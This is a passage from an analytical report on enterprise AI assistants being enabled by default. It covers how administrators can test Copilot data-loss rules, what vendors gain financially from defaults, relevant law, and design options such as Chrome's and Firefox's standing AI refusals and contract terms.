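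Commercial priorities may affect how often faults occur and how long they last, because a company decides what to test and which alerts to build. GitHub, for example, added its alert for delayed policies only after delays had occurred. This is common in software and doesn't imply bad faith, but it gives administrators a reason to run their own tests.

### How to check a setting

The hospital can test its rule on labelled patient letters with an invented letter and a test account, but a single question to Copilot is not enough. The account needs the same licence and permissions as an ordinary employee's, and the test has several steps:

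1. Before switching the rule on, ask Copilot about a labelled letter and save the answer. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, recommends this baseline, because a refusal after the change means little if Copilot could not find the letter before it.
2. Create a second letter without the label. Copilot should still be able to summarise this one after the rule takes effect. If it can't, something other than the rule may be responsible.
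3. Put copies of the labelled letter wherever staff keep such material, including Drafts and Sent Items. A test with a message in the inbox would have passed throughout the fault of early 2026.
4. Switch the rule on, wait for as long as the vendor says a change can take, and ask the same questions from each app and web address that staff use. Ask more than once, since an assistant's answers vary.
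5. Search the audit log for both letters.

Office 365 for IT Pros ran a similar test after the email fault, using a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content. This counts as a pass, because Microsoft designed the rule to stop Copilot from using an item's content but still let it list the item as a source. File names can themselves be revealing, so staff should also keep patients' names out of them.

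For the last step, an administrator can filter the audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance console, for "Interacted with Copilot", according to Microsoft. Copilot activity is recorded automatically if the organisation has auditing turned on. Records can take half an hour to appear, and some administrative events take several hours. If the log shows that Copilot opened the unlabelled letter but has no sign that it used the labelled one, the rule is probably working. If neither letter appears, the problem may be with the log.

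Since late 2025, Microsoft (2025) has also logged administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying an agent or changing its settings.

A single test shows only that the control worked that day. The administrator needs to repeat it after an app update, a licence change or a notice that mentions the setting. Tests also need to run on a regular schedule, because faults occur without warning. If a fault lasts *L* days and the administrator tests every *T* days, the chance that at least one test falls during the fault is *L*/*T*, or 100% if *T* is no longer than *L*. The table applies this to a 28-day fault, assuming that it can begin at any point between tests and that the test covers the right folder.

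| Time between tests | Chance of catching the fault | Average delay before a test catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100% | 3.5 days |
| 4 weeks | 100% | 14 days |
| 3 months | 31% | 14 days |
| 1 year | 8% | 14 days |

A monthly test seems a reasonable minimum for a rule that protects patient letters. A yearly test would miss most faults of this length. The work may not be worthwhile for less sensitive settings.

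Large organisations will want to automate some of these checks, and automation can cost extra. In July 2026, michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365* reported that managing Copilot agents by script still depended on methods that Microsoft does not support for regular use and required an Agent 365 licence. Administrators can do the same work by hand in the console at no extra charge.

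Besides testing, the hospital needs a way to protect the letters while it waits for the vendor to fix a fault. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends using Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole document sites from Copilot, alongside the label-based rule. If one fails, the other may still protect a file. But Restricted Content Discovery doesn't cover email, so it would not have kept Copilot out of the two Outlook folders in early 2026. To protect those folders, the administrator would have had to block Copilot Chat until the fix arrived.

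## Why vendors set these defaults, and what has made them change course

A default, unlike a software fault, can earn the vendor money for as long as it stays in place. Vendors also turn assistants on for reasons many customers would accept. They have sometimes postponed a default after complaints.

### What the vendors stand to earn

In January 2026, Microsoft published its first figure for paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licences, 15 million. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) calculated that this was about 3.3% of all commercial seats (a seat is one person's licence). Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid Copilot seats on its July earnings call. Microsoft 365 had reached 470 million seats in total by October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*), but Microsoft gave no new number of Copilot users that month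 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Dividing the July figure by the October total gives about 6.4%, which is probably a little low because sales are likely to have continued since July.

That leaves roughly 440 million seats without the paid Copilot. If a Copilot licence brought in a hypothetical $20 a month, selling licences for 1% of those seats would be worth a little over $1 billion a year. Copilot Chat reaches many of these people at no extra charge, so it can work as a free sample. In the search-engine experiment, a third of the people who were paid to switch to Bing for two weeks kept using it afterwards. A vendor can therefore gain from putting an assistant in front of employees who have shown no interest in it.

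Microsoft also depends increasingly on earning more from each customer. In the year to July, commercial seats grew by 6%, mostly in packages for smaller businesses and frontline workers, while revenue from the commercial Microsoft 365 cloud grew by 14%. Revenue per seat therefore rose by around 7.5%, which accounts for more than half of the growth. Microsoft credits this rise to Copilot and its more expensive packages. One of these, E7, combines Copilot with security products and a system for managing agents, and customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months. If Microsoft counts these among its 30 million paid Copilot seats, as seems likely, some of the 30 million belong to organisations that mainly wanted the rest of the package.

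When Google raised Workspace prices in January 2025, it included its assistant, Gemini, in the price for everyone. In Google's own example, the Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user per month. Customers who had been paying another $20 for Gemini saved $18, and everyone else paid $2 more. If one user in ten had been paying the $20, Google lost an average of $2 per user, the same amount as the price increase. The change therefore raised Google's income if fewer than one in ten had been paying for Gemini, leaving out the cost of running it and any customers Google gained or lost.

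After that change, a company that turned Gemini off paid the same as one that used it every day, and Google saved the cost of running it for that company. Google therefore has a less direct motive to keep Gemini on than it would if it sold Gemini separately. A customer who never uses the assistant has less reason to accept the higher price at the next renewal.

GitHub took a similar step in October 2026, when it included access to Copilot in its Enterprise licences. But it had begun charging for use a few months earlier, which reverses the incentive, because extra questions can now bring in money that they wouldn't under a flat price, where they only add to the vendor's costs. The features that GitHub turned on by default on 22 October may therefore add to some customers' bills.

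Microsoft is moving the same way with Cowork and other Copilot features. Millward reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by usage grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that charging for both seats and usage increases revenue per user. He also said Microsoft did not want customers to buy more than they needed.

Vendors report usage to investors as well as revenue. Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, and said in July that customers now reach that level within days of deployment instead of months. The change could be due to a better product or to a button that Microsoft pins for everyone by default, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

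### Microsoft's ten recommended settings

*Optimize Microsoft Copilot configuration settings*, a guide for administrators (Microsoft, 2026), shows the connection between settings and sales unusually clearly. It recommends ten settings meant to improve "adoption, satisfaction, and retention" and to help move tenants "from at‑risk to healthy states".

The guide does not define "at risk". In the subscription business, an at-risk account is usually one that may not renew, and a healthy one uses the product a lot. To a compliance administrator, "retention" means keeping records for a set period, but next to "adoption" it almost certainly means keeping customers, or at least keeping people using the product. On this reading, the hypothetical hospital would count as at risk if it turned off web search and kept transcripts out of clinical meetings, even if those choices protected its patients.

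The table compares the guide's reasons for six of the settings with considerations that a cautious administrator might add.

| Setting | Why Microsoft recommends it | What else an administrator might consider |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Adds current public information to answers | Copilot sends Bing search queries based on what employees typed |
| Copilot app on the Windows taskbar | Makes Copilot easier to reach and increases adoption | Employees who never looked for the assistant will see it all day |
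| Microsoft's own agents, such as Researcher | Provide deeper analysis from several sources | Researcher may use Claude, which the organisation may not have approved |
| Transcription of Teams meetings | Gives Copilot the text it needs for summaries and questions | The organisation may have to store, delete or disclose the transcripts |
| A suitable update channel | Delivers new Copilot features reliably | Computers on the slowest channel do not get the Copilot app automatically |
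| Feedback and logs | Help Microsoft improve Copilot and show administrators where users struggle | The organisation sends more diagnostic data to Microsoft |

An administrator who moves computers off the slowest update channel to get Copilot's features may also unintentionally make those computers eligible for automatic installation of the app.

Most of this is sensible advice for an organisation that has bought Copilot and wants people to use it. Microsoft also notes that web search stays under the administrator's control and that the organisation's security policies apply to transcripts. The guide is less suitable for an organisation still deciding how much of Copilot it wants. It calls tenants with these settings "correctly configured", which sounds like a technical judgement and could lead an administrator to treat a sales goal as a security standard. In the research on defaults, implied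 endorsement was one of the better-supported reasons people follow them.

The guide claims that correctly configured tenants show "measurable improvements in usage, engagement, and satisfaction", but gives no measurements. Organisations that like Copilot are more likely both to turn everything on and to use it, so tenants with the settings on would show higher usage even if the settings had no effect. Microsoft could test the claim by recommending the settings to half of a random sample of tenants and comparing the two halves later. Even if the settings increased usage, an administrator would still not know whether they suit the organisation.

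### The case for turning assistants on

Sales are the best evidence that organisations want these products. Paid Copilot seats doubled in about six months. On its July call, Microsoft reported that user satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters. It also said that NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial in which users saved an average of 43 minutes each per day, but it did not explain on the call how the trial had measured the time.

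Copilot Chat costs nothing extra, so the share of organisations that would accept it must be larger than the roughly 6% of seats that have the paid product. If more than half would accept it, then by the earlier calculation, turning it on by default gives fewer organisations the wrong result than leaving it off.

However, the buyers had all chosen Copilot, NHS England after a trial, and satisfaction scores come from people who use it. Microsoft can't infer from either what the administrators of other tenants would choose. The number of administrators who leave Chat on doesn't show this either, because some leave it on through inattention or because turning it off takes effort.

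Vendors also argue for uniformity. GitHub said it planned to merge three Copilot policies to provide "a strong, consistent Copilot experience". Separate settings do make software harder to test. Ten independent on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, and no vendor can test all of them in every app. If most customers see the same buttons, support staff can also help more quickly and security fixes are easier to check.

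This is a good argument for having few settings, but it doesn't settle whether they should be on or off by default, since a product that is off for everyone is just as uniform. Vendors also accept complexity when it suits them. For example, Microsoft's policy for removing the consumer Copilot app has three conditions, each of which makes the result harder to predict.

Microsoft does not support network blocks on Copilot Chat because it has built Chat so deeply into its applications. That is a fair technical reason, but Microsoft chose how deeply to build Chat in, and its choice makes customers depend more on Microsoft's own controls.

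Security teams may find the argument about contracts and records more persuasive. Microsoft reported in July that Purview had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions, nearly 360% more than a year earlier. An employer has no comparable record of what staff paste into a personal chatbot account.

As with personal Copilot plans at work, the argument depends on what employees would otherwise use. It is a much weaker reason to add agents or another model provider for people with a managed assistant, because the contract already protected them.

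### Different defaults for different customers

Vendors already use different defaults for different groups. In a single week in November, for example, GitHub added two models to Copilot. It left Claude Fable 5.2 off for companies until an administrator turned it on, but set no such condition for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Feature | Where it starts on | Where it starts off | Possible reason for the difference |
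|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Tenants outside the EEA | Tenants in the EEA | TechRadar mentions EU rulings but names none |
| Claude in Microsoft Copilot (main setting, until 9 December 2026) | Most commercial tenants elsewhere | EU, EFTA and UK tenants | Anthropic processed the data in the United States |
| Web search in Copilot Chat | Commercial tenants | US government community and defence tenants | Microsoft's documentation gives none |
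| Claude Fable 5.2 in GitHub Copilot | – | Business and Enterprise customers | The model requires data retention |

These differences show that other defaults are feasible. Microsoft can distribute its Office programs across the EEA without automatically installing the Copilot app, and can run Copilot Chat for government customers with web search off until someone turns it on. A vendor that says a feature must be on by default for technical reasons would need to explain why it can be off by default elsewhere.

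The causes are harder to establish. TechRadar attributes the EEA exclusion to "recent EU rulings" but doesn't quote Microsoft saying so. Microsoft may have been complying with a particular law, avoiding a dispute over one that might apply, or expecting European customers to object, and any of these would produce the same exclusion.

Claude seems to be the clearest case of a default set because of where data is processed, but the UK complicates that explanation. If Microsoft had kept Claude off in Europe only because Anthropic processed the data in the United States, the default should change only where the processing moves. But the default is also due to change in the UK on 9 December, and Microsoft has not promised to move the processing there. Data location may still have been the main reason in the EU, but something else must have contributed to the UK decision, perhaps the convenience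 of a single schedule.

Microsoft does not always treat European customers more cautiously than others. They lost part of the setting for pinning Copilot Chat six months before everyone else. Microsoft also plans to turn on usage-based billing by default for some new subscriptions in markets that include Germany, France and Italy.

### Consumer law and business customers

The most direct legal challenge to the sale of an AI assistant concerns households. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over its Personal and Family plans. It alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that left out Copilot and kept the old price. The annual price of the Personal plan had risen 45%, to A$159. Subscribers could find the Classic plan only by starting to cancel.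 In November, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to the Classic plan.

The Commission brought this case under consumer law, alleging that Microsoft had misled people, although it also enforces competition law. The 2.7 million did not include employers with Microsoft 365 business contracts. But the alleged conduct resembles Google's hiding of a Gemini switch, which its business customers had to ask support to reveal.

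Competition law does protect businesses, because its rules on tying one product to another apply whoever the buyer is. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office packages without Teams at a lower price, after a complaint from Slack, a rival messaging company. Copilot was not part of that case. Microsoft lists the versions without Teams among the licences that include Copilot Chat, so a customer who buys one of them still receives Copilot Chat without ordering it.

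In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced a broader investigation, to open in May, into whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, a designation that would let the authority impose rules on the company's conduct. The law normally allows nine months, so a decision would be due in early 2027. Until then, the investigation gives administrators no new right to refuse anything.

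Data protection law applies more directly to defaults, but it places the duty on the customer. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to ensure that by default it processes only the data it needs for each purpose. For a workplace assistant, the controller is usually the employer. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on this article, controllers that use off-the-shelf software should switch off functions that have no legal basis. If a vendor turns on a feature that reads staff email, the employer may therefore be legally required to find the setting and turn it off.

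The GDPR also gives employers some protection against their vendors. A vendor that processes data for an employer needs the employer's authorisation to bring in another processor, such as Anthropic. If that authorisation is general, the vendor must tell the employer about the change and give it a chance to object. But the GDPR doesn't require the vendor to keep the feature off if the employer doesn't reply.

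The EU AI Act adds duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as systems for recruiting staff or evaluating their performance. These organisations must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, tell affected workers about it and keep its logs for at least six months. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

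An assistant that drafts emails is not high-risk in itself. But if it is on for everyone, staff can put it to a high-risk use without the employer deciding to, for example when a manager asks it to rank job applicants. The default log retention period might then be too short. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, but six calendar months are at least 181 days, so an employer who relied on those logs to meet the six-month record-keeping duty would fall short by at least a day.

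### Public bodies that objected

Parliaments and public services are large customers with strict confidentiality duties, so their objections might carry weight. The Swiss Parliament discussed Copilot Chat in 2026 after it appeared there unrequested. In the headline of a report that Asböck links to, the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* accuses Microsoft of converting parliament's computers on its own authority and raises the possibility of confidential documents becoming training data for American AI.

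Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on organisations' content, which addresses the first complaint in that headline but not the second, that an assistant appeared on a legislature's computers before anyone there had decided to have it.

By September, Microsoft had made it simpler for administrators to disable Copilot Chat. The Swiss may have brought this about, but Asböck mentions the two events together without saying that one caused the other. Microsoft was also reorganising its app controls at the time, so the cause is unknown.

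In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features on the devices it issues to members and staff because its technical department could not guarantee the security of data those features sent to outside services. A public body with its own specialists can do this without waiting for a vendor, but the decision did not change the vendors' defaults for anyone else.

NHS England's decision in favour of Copilot shows that public bodies disagree about these assistants. The Swiss case also involved an objection to the order of events, which an organisation could raise even if it would have accepted Chat had it been asked first.

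### The default that Microsoft postponed twice

The clearest case of a vendor changing course after complaints concerns billing. In September 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot Business, its version for organisations with up to 300 seats, would come with usage-based billing turned on for new subscriptions bought through resellers. DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026) reproduces the announcement, notice MC1476200, under Microsoft's own title. A small firm that wanted predictable costs might not have guessed from that title that the notice was about a new kind of charge.

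| Date in 2026 | What Microsoft announced | When the default would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Usage-based billing on by default | 2 November |
| By 2 October | A delay, and details of a default spending limit | 1 December |
| 4 November | A second delay, with at least 30 days for partners to test the system first | Between January and March 2027 |

Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* that the limit would be 4,000 Copilot Credits per user per month. If a credit cost one US cent, a firm with 50 users could run up $2,000 a month without anyone there choosing usage-based billing. The reseller can stop the charges by lowering the limit to zero.

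Microsoft attributed the second delay to feedback. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "We heard your feedback and are adjusting the effective dates." This statement is better evidence of cause than anything available for the EEA exclusion or the Swiss case, though a company may have other reasons that it prefers not to mention, such as a billing system that isn't ready.

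The feedback came from the companies that sell Copilot. Microsoft has about 500,000 partners, which have to explain unexpected bills to customers and perhaps collect the money. They also benefit if Copilot succeeds, so they could object to the timing without objecting to the product. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, one of these partners, told Millward that paying by usage can suit customers better, because as many as 80% of a firm's users might be wasting a licence. An administrator who wants no assistant at all has less to offer Microsoft in return for a concession.

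Microsoft moved the date and gave partners more time to test, but billing will still be on by default when the policy takes effect. It responded similarly to the 2019 protests over employees' software purchases. In both cases, the complaints made opting out easier, but administrators or resellers still had to do it.

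## Designs meant to keep a refusal in force

Complaints have sometimes led vendors to postpone a change or make opting out easier, but administrators still had to opt out each time. A refusal would last longer if it also covered features the vendor hasn't released yet, or if it depended less on the vendor's own settings. Several designs attempt one or the other, and some are already in use.

### Standing refusals in Chrome and Firefox

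A standing refusal is a single recorded choice that also applies to future features. GitHub's feature default works this way when an administrator sets it to "Disabled". Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers have similar settings for their built-in AI features.

Chrome has a policy named GenAiDefaultSettings. According to Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025), it sets the default for both new and existing generative AI features, and administrators can expect new ones "to launch with the controls they have selected". An administrator can allow the features and let Google use the data to improve its models, allow them without that use, or refuse them. Unless an administrator changes the setting, the features are allowed for every customer, and Google can use the data to improve its models except at schools and at companies that manage Chrome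 through its cloud service.

Chromium (2024), the open-source code underlying Chrome, shows how the policy works. The browser goes through a list of AI features, each with its own policy. If an administrator has set a feature's policy, the browser keeps that setting. Otherwise it applies the general default. A refusal set as the default therefore covers a new feature only if Google has added that feature to the list, and any feature an administrator explicitly allowed earlier stays on. The code also contains a "kill switch" that stops the browser from applying the default.

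Google now lists 19 features that the default covers, from a writing aid to Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that can use the contents of the page on screen. But it is less clear from the release notes whether the default also covers additions to those features. Chrome 145 let employees share their open tabs with AI Mode, a search assistant. Google's *Chrome 146 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list both the general default and a policy called SearchContentSharingSettings as ways to prevent this. For sharing Google Drive files, which Chrome 146 added, the notes list only SearchContentSharingSettings. The general default probably still works, because the browser applies it to a listed feature when nobody has set that feature's own policy. An administrator with confidential files in Drive should test this or set both.

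A standing refusal can also help when a vendor retires a setting. In Chrome 147, Google deprecated three policies for Lens, its visual search tool, and told administrators to use SearchContentSharingSettings instead, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*. An administrator who had refused Lens only through the old policies would have no choice recorded in the new one. If they had also set the general default to refuse, the browser should have applied that refusal to the features the new policy controls.

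Google once left these features off by default for education customers. Chromium's *Revert "Update GenAI policy defaults and descriptions based on upcoming change"* records a plan to change the default for schools and other customers to "enabled" in Chrome 130. A school that wanted the features off but had never saved that setting would have lost its refusal, much as GitHub's customers did two years later.

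The biggest gap in coverage is that administrators can set the general default only in Google's Admin console, as Google's *Gemini in Chrome* explains. A company that manages Chrome with another firm's tools has to refuse each feature separately, and Gemini in Chrome is allowed until the company refuses it. Administrators can also misread the settings, because the value 1 in the general default allows AI features without using the data to improve models, while 1 in the policy for Gemini in Chrome turns the assistant off.

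Firefox gives individual users a switch called "Block AI enhancements", which Mozilla introduced in version 148 in February 2026. It hides current and future generative AI features and stops pop-ups that promote them. Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that users' choices "stay in place across updates". A user can still make exceptions, for example by keeping page translation while blocking everything else.

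Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* lists three exemptions from the switch. The switch doesn't affect older kinds of machine learning that classify, rank or personalise. It doesn't affect websites or search engines, so an employee can still open a chatbot in a tab. It блocks browser extensions from using Firefox's own AI, but they can still use an outside service.

Mozilla's *AIControls* describes a version for administrators, who can set the default to "blocked" and lock it so that employees can't change it. Without the lock, an employee can turn the features back on. The policy works from Firefox 149.0.2, but organisations on the Extended Support Release, which changes less often, had to wait for version 153.

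Mozilla's promise to administrators is narrower than its promise to users. The administrator's default applies only to the eight "AI features listed below". Mozilla added AI-generated widgets to the list in version 162, but does not say that it will list every new feature from the day it launches. The policy also overlaps with an older one, *GenerativeAI*, which has its own general off switch but no entries for translation or image descriptions. Mozilla does not explain on either page which policy takes precedence if an organisation has set both, so an administrator who moves from one to the other should test the result.

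| | Chrome's general default | Firefox's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Features covered | 19 that Google lists | Eight that Mozilla lists for administrators |
| Future features | Google says they start with the administrator's setting | Blocked under the user's switch; the administrator's policy refers only to listed features |
| Features configured separately | Keep their own setting | Keep their own setting |
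| Main exemptions | Browsers managed with other firms' tools; other companies' AI websites | Older machine learning; websites and search engines; extensions that use outside AI |
| Updates | Google makes no separate promise about saved choices | Mozilla says users' choices survive |

In both browsers, the vendor decides what counts as an AI feature. If Google or Mozilla classes a new feature as ordinary search or autofill, a standing refusal of AI won't block it. Even so, both designs let an administrator refuse AI features once, which gives much better protection than refusing each one as it appears.

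### Making the administrator choose

A vendor could also set no default and ask every administrator to decide. Economists call this "active decision", and the best-known evidence on it again comes from pensions.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that had required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) retirement plan. In late 1997 the company switched to enrolment by telephone, and anyone who did nothing stayed out. Three months after joining the company, 69% of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The later group would have needed about 30 months to reach the same pattern of saving. The study did not assign employees at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

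Carroll and colleagues also modelled when an employer should require a choice. Requiring one works best if people tend to put decisions off and want very different things, because any single default would then be wrong for many of them and they would be slow to correct it. A default works better if most people want roughly the same thing, or if many know too little to choose well.

The case for requiring a choice seems to fit administrators in two respects. A hospital and a games studio want different things from an AI assistant, and busy administrators postpone decisions. The case is weaker on knowledge, because an administrator may have only the vendor's description of a feature on the day it appears.

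The earlier model of defaults gives a rough idea of the benefit. In its invented example, 60% of organisations do not want a feature, and turning it on by default gives it to 36% of all organisations against their wishes. If everyone had to choose and chose carefully, that figure would be zero. But suppose a share *r* of the objectors click "enable" just to clear the question. The share of organisations with an unwanted feature is then

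0.6 × *r*

If *r* is 30%, this comes to 18%, half the figure under the "on" default. The required choice loses its advantage only when *r* reaches 60%.

That could happen if the questions come often enough. Google's notes for Chrome 147 list a planned move to releases every two weeks. If ten new features arrived each month and each took half an hour to assess, an administrator would need five hours. An administrator with only one hour a month would assess two properly and guess at the rest. People who see many consent requests learn to click through them, and administrators probably would too.

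The company in the pension study could also wait 30 days for a form, because an employee outside the plan lost little in a month, but a vendor needs some setting to apply until the administrator answers. The required choice is an opt-in with a reminder if the feature stays off in the meantime, and an opt-out if it comes on. The vendor could lock administrators out of the console until they answer, but then someone trying to disable a stolen account might have to decide about an AI assistant first.

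Most of these problems would shrink if the vendor asked administrators a single question, whether all future features should start on or off. An administrator can answer that without knowing anything about a particular product, and either answer becomes a standing choice. GitHub considered something like this for its models in August 2026. It would also have solved the problem of silent refusals, because every administrator would have had to record an answer.

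### Controlling the data instead of the button

A control attached to data, such as an organisation's confidential letters, might last longer than one attached to a button. The letters stay confidential even though buttons and apps change often, and the control should also apply to any entry point that the vendor adds later.

Google's Workspace Intelligence settings of April 2026 determine whether Gemini may search Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. All four sources are on by default. An administrator can turn off any of them for everyone or for chosen groups, and employees have no setting of their own. Google's Business editions also include these controls, but not the switches for individual services.

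Turning off a source stops Gemini from searching it, but if an employee names a particular file from that source in a request, Gemini still uses the file. Google gives this example for Drive.

Suppose the hypothetical hospital turns off Drive. A secretary who asks Gemini what the hospital has written to a certain patient should get nothing from Drive. But if the secretary selects a letter and asks for a summary, Gemini will provide one. The setting reduces the risk that someone will stumble on a letter, which is the main danger where file permissions are too broad, but it doesn't enforce the hospital's decision that no AI assistant may read patient correspondence. A data loss prevention rule that bars an assistant from using labelled content comes closer, as long as staff label the letters.

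Other products can reach Drive under different settings. Gemini Enterprise, which Google sells separately, has its own controls over access to Workspace data, and an organisation with more than one type of licence has to set them for each. Chrome's AI Mode can take Drive files as context under the browser policy described above. A hospital that used all three products would have to check settings in three places to apply one decision about one set of letters.

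Google handled one change to these settings well. When it moved the Gemini Enterprise controls to a new page in April, it said the new settings would inherit administrators' existing choices (Google, 2026). Microsoft and GitHub could make the same promise whenever they merge or move a control, at least where the old options have equivalents.

The most reliable way to keep an assistant away from data is to store it where the assistant has no access, such as a patient record system with no connection to Workspace. Staff lose the convenience of keeping everything together, and the separation fails if they download letters and save them in Drive.

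### Controls outside the vendor's software

All the designs described so far depend on the vendor's software to carry out the administrator's choice. An organisation can also act through its network, the devices it manages or its contract with the vendor.

Network blocking stops traffic to chosen addresses before it reaches the vendor. It works well for a separate AI service that the organisation doesn't otherwise use, because nothing else breaks, but badly for an assistant inside software that staff need all day. Microsoft does not support network blocks on Copilot Chat, because the assistant is "deeply integrated with applications" and a block can have unpredictable results. If a block breaks Outlook, the organisation has to find the cause itself, and may have to do so again whenever Microsoft changes an address.

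The consumer Copilot is hard to block by web address. Microsoft lists five addresses for it, two of which are pages on Bing. A filter that checks only the site's name has to block all of Bing or none of it. To block just those two pages, the organisation would have to decrypt and inspect employees' web traffic, which is expensive and raises privacy problems. Since the Copilot apps merged in August 2026, people have also been able to use personal accounts at the work version's address. A network block doesn't affect phones using mobile data.

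Device management lets an organisation send settings to its computers and decide which programs can run on them. It suits organisations that need to prove what they have refused. For example, STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces a US defence security baseline's rule against AI features in Chrome's developer tools, along with a check for auditors. Those features can send error messages, code snippets and details of network requests to Google. The rule covers only these features, so someone has to write another rule when Google adds other AI features.

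It may also conflict with Chrome's standing refusal. In Chromium's 2024 code, the general default changed the browser's behaviour without setting each feature's own policy. An auditor who checked only the individual policy could report it as missing even where the general default had blocked the feature.

The vendor still decides what a device policy does. Microsoft has a policy for the AI model that its Edge browser downloads to employees' computers. If an administrator sets the policy to "Disallowed", Edge does not download the model, and it deletes any existing copy. But if the administrator disables the policy, or never configures it, Edge downloads the model automatically. Someone in a hurry could easily disable the policy, thinking that this disables the model.

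In August 2026, Microsoft published policies for its consumer Copilot app that apply to version 146 or later, so an administrator can't assume that the policies control an older copy. Blocking the app with a tool such as AppLocker depends less on the app's settings, but it doesn't remove Copilot from Word or from a website.

A contract could require the vendor to leave new AI features off until the customer agrees in writing, to give longer notice, or to carry existing refusals over when it replaces a setting. Vendors already use different defaults for different regions and types of customer, so they could probably do this for a large customer. A government department might get such terms, but a firm of 20 people that accepts standard terms online almost certainly won't.

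Even a well-written contract clause can't itself prevent a vendor from turning a feature on by mistake. The customer may then be able to claim compensation or leave, but the assistant may already have processed the letters. The clause also has to describe what it forbids. A ban on "new AI features" could lead to the same arguments about definitions as the browsers' switches, and an update to an existing feature might not count as new. A contract is most useful alongside a technical control, because it gives the vendor a reason to keep that control working.

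### What a refusal costs

A standing refusal also blocks features the organisation would have liked. Google warns that refusing Chrome's AI features may limit core functions of the browser. The general default covers features such as automated password change, which a security team might want, and an extension of Chrome's autofill, which few administrators would think of as generative AI. In Firefox, blocking all AI features removes page translation and the automatic descriptions of images in PDFs that help blind readers.

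Administrators can reduce this drawback by making exceptions. Mozilla's example for administrators blocks AI features by default, locks that choice and leaves translation available. But someone has to notice and assess each feature before making an exception for it. If the organisation reviews new features every three months, a useful one waits about six weeks on average. That delay matters little for a writing aid but more for a feature that protects accounts or makes documents accessible.

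Refusing data sources makes the assistant less useful to people who are allowed to use it. With Drive off, employees have to find and name the right file themselves, and Google recommends leaving every source on for the best performance. That advice is accurate about performance but leaves out the hospital's duties to its patients. Network blocks disable the most functions if they break other programs, and contract terms may lead to a higher price or a slower negotiation.

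An organisation can combine designs. The hospital could use a standing refusal in its browsers together with a rule on labelled letters, and accept that some employees will go without features they would have used. In the table, "documented" means that a vendor's documentation or published research supports the point, and "untested" means that the answer rests on reasoning or that the documentation doesn't settle it.

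| Design | Coverage | Persistence | Effect | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's general default | Documented for 19 features, only in browsers managed through Google's console | Documented for new features in general; untested for any that Google leaves off its list | Documented: blocks listed features that have no setting of their own | Untested: an audit of individual policies may miss it |
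| Firefox's administrator policy | Documented for eight features; websites and extensions using outside AI are exempt | Untested for features not yet listed; the promise about updates concerns users' choices | Documented: hides blocked features and deletes downloaded models | Untested: the administrator has to try each feature |
| Required choice | Untested: depends on the setting behind the question | Untested: the vendor could still replace the setting | Documented for pensions; untested for AI assistants | Untested, but every tenant would have a recorded answer |
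| Workspace Intelligence source controls | Documented for four sources; Gemini Enterprise has separate controls | Untested for entry points that Google adds later | Documented: stops searches but not the use of named files | Untested: requires one request that names a file and one that doesn't |
| Network blocking | Untested outside the organisation's own network, where it probably fails | Untested: a change of address can defeat it | Documented for Copilot Chat: unpredictable, and Microsoft does not support it | Untested: network logs can show blocked requests but not other routes |
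| Device policies | Untested on personal devices, which they normally don't reach | Documented limit: Microsoft's new Copilot app policies need version 146 or later | Documented for Edge's local model: refusal deletes it | Documented for Chrome's developer tools: the defence baseline includes a check |
| Contract terms | Untested: depends on the wording | Untested: lasts at most until the contract ends or changes | Untested: gives a remedy but does not block the assistant | Untested: the customer needs logs or a right to audit |
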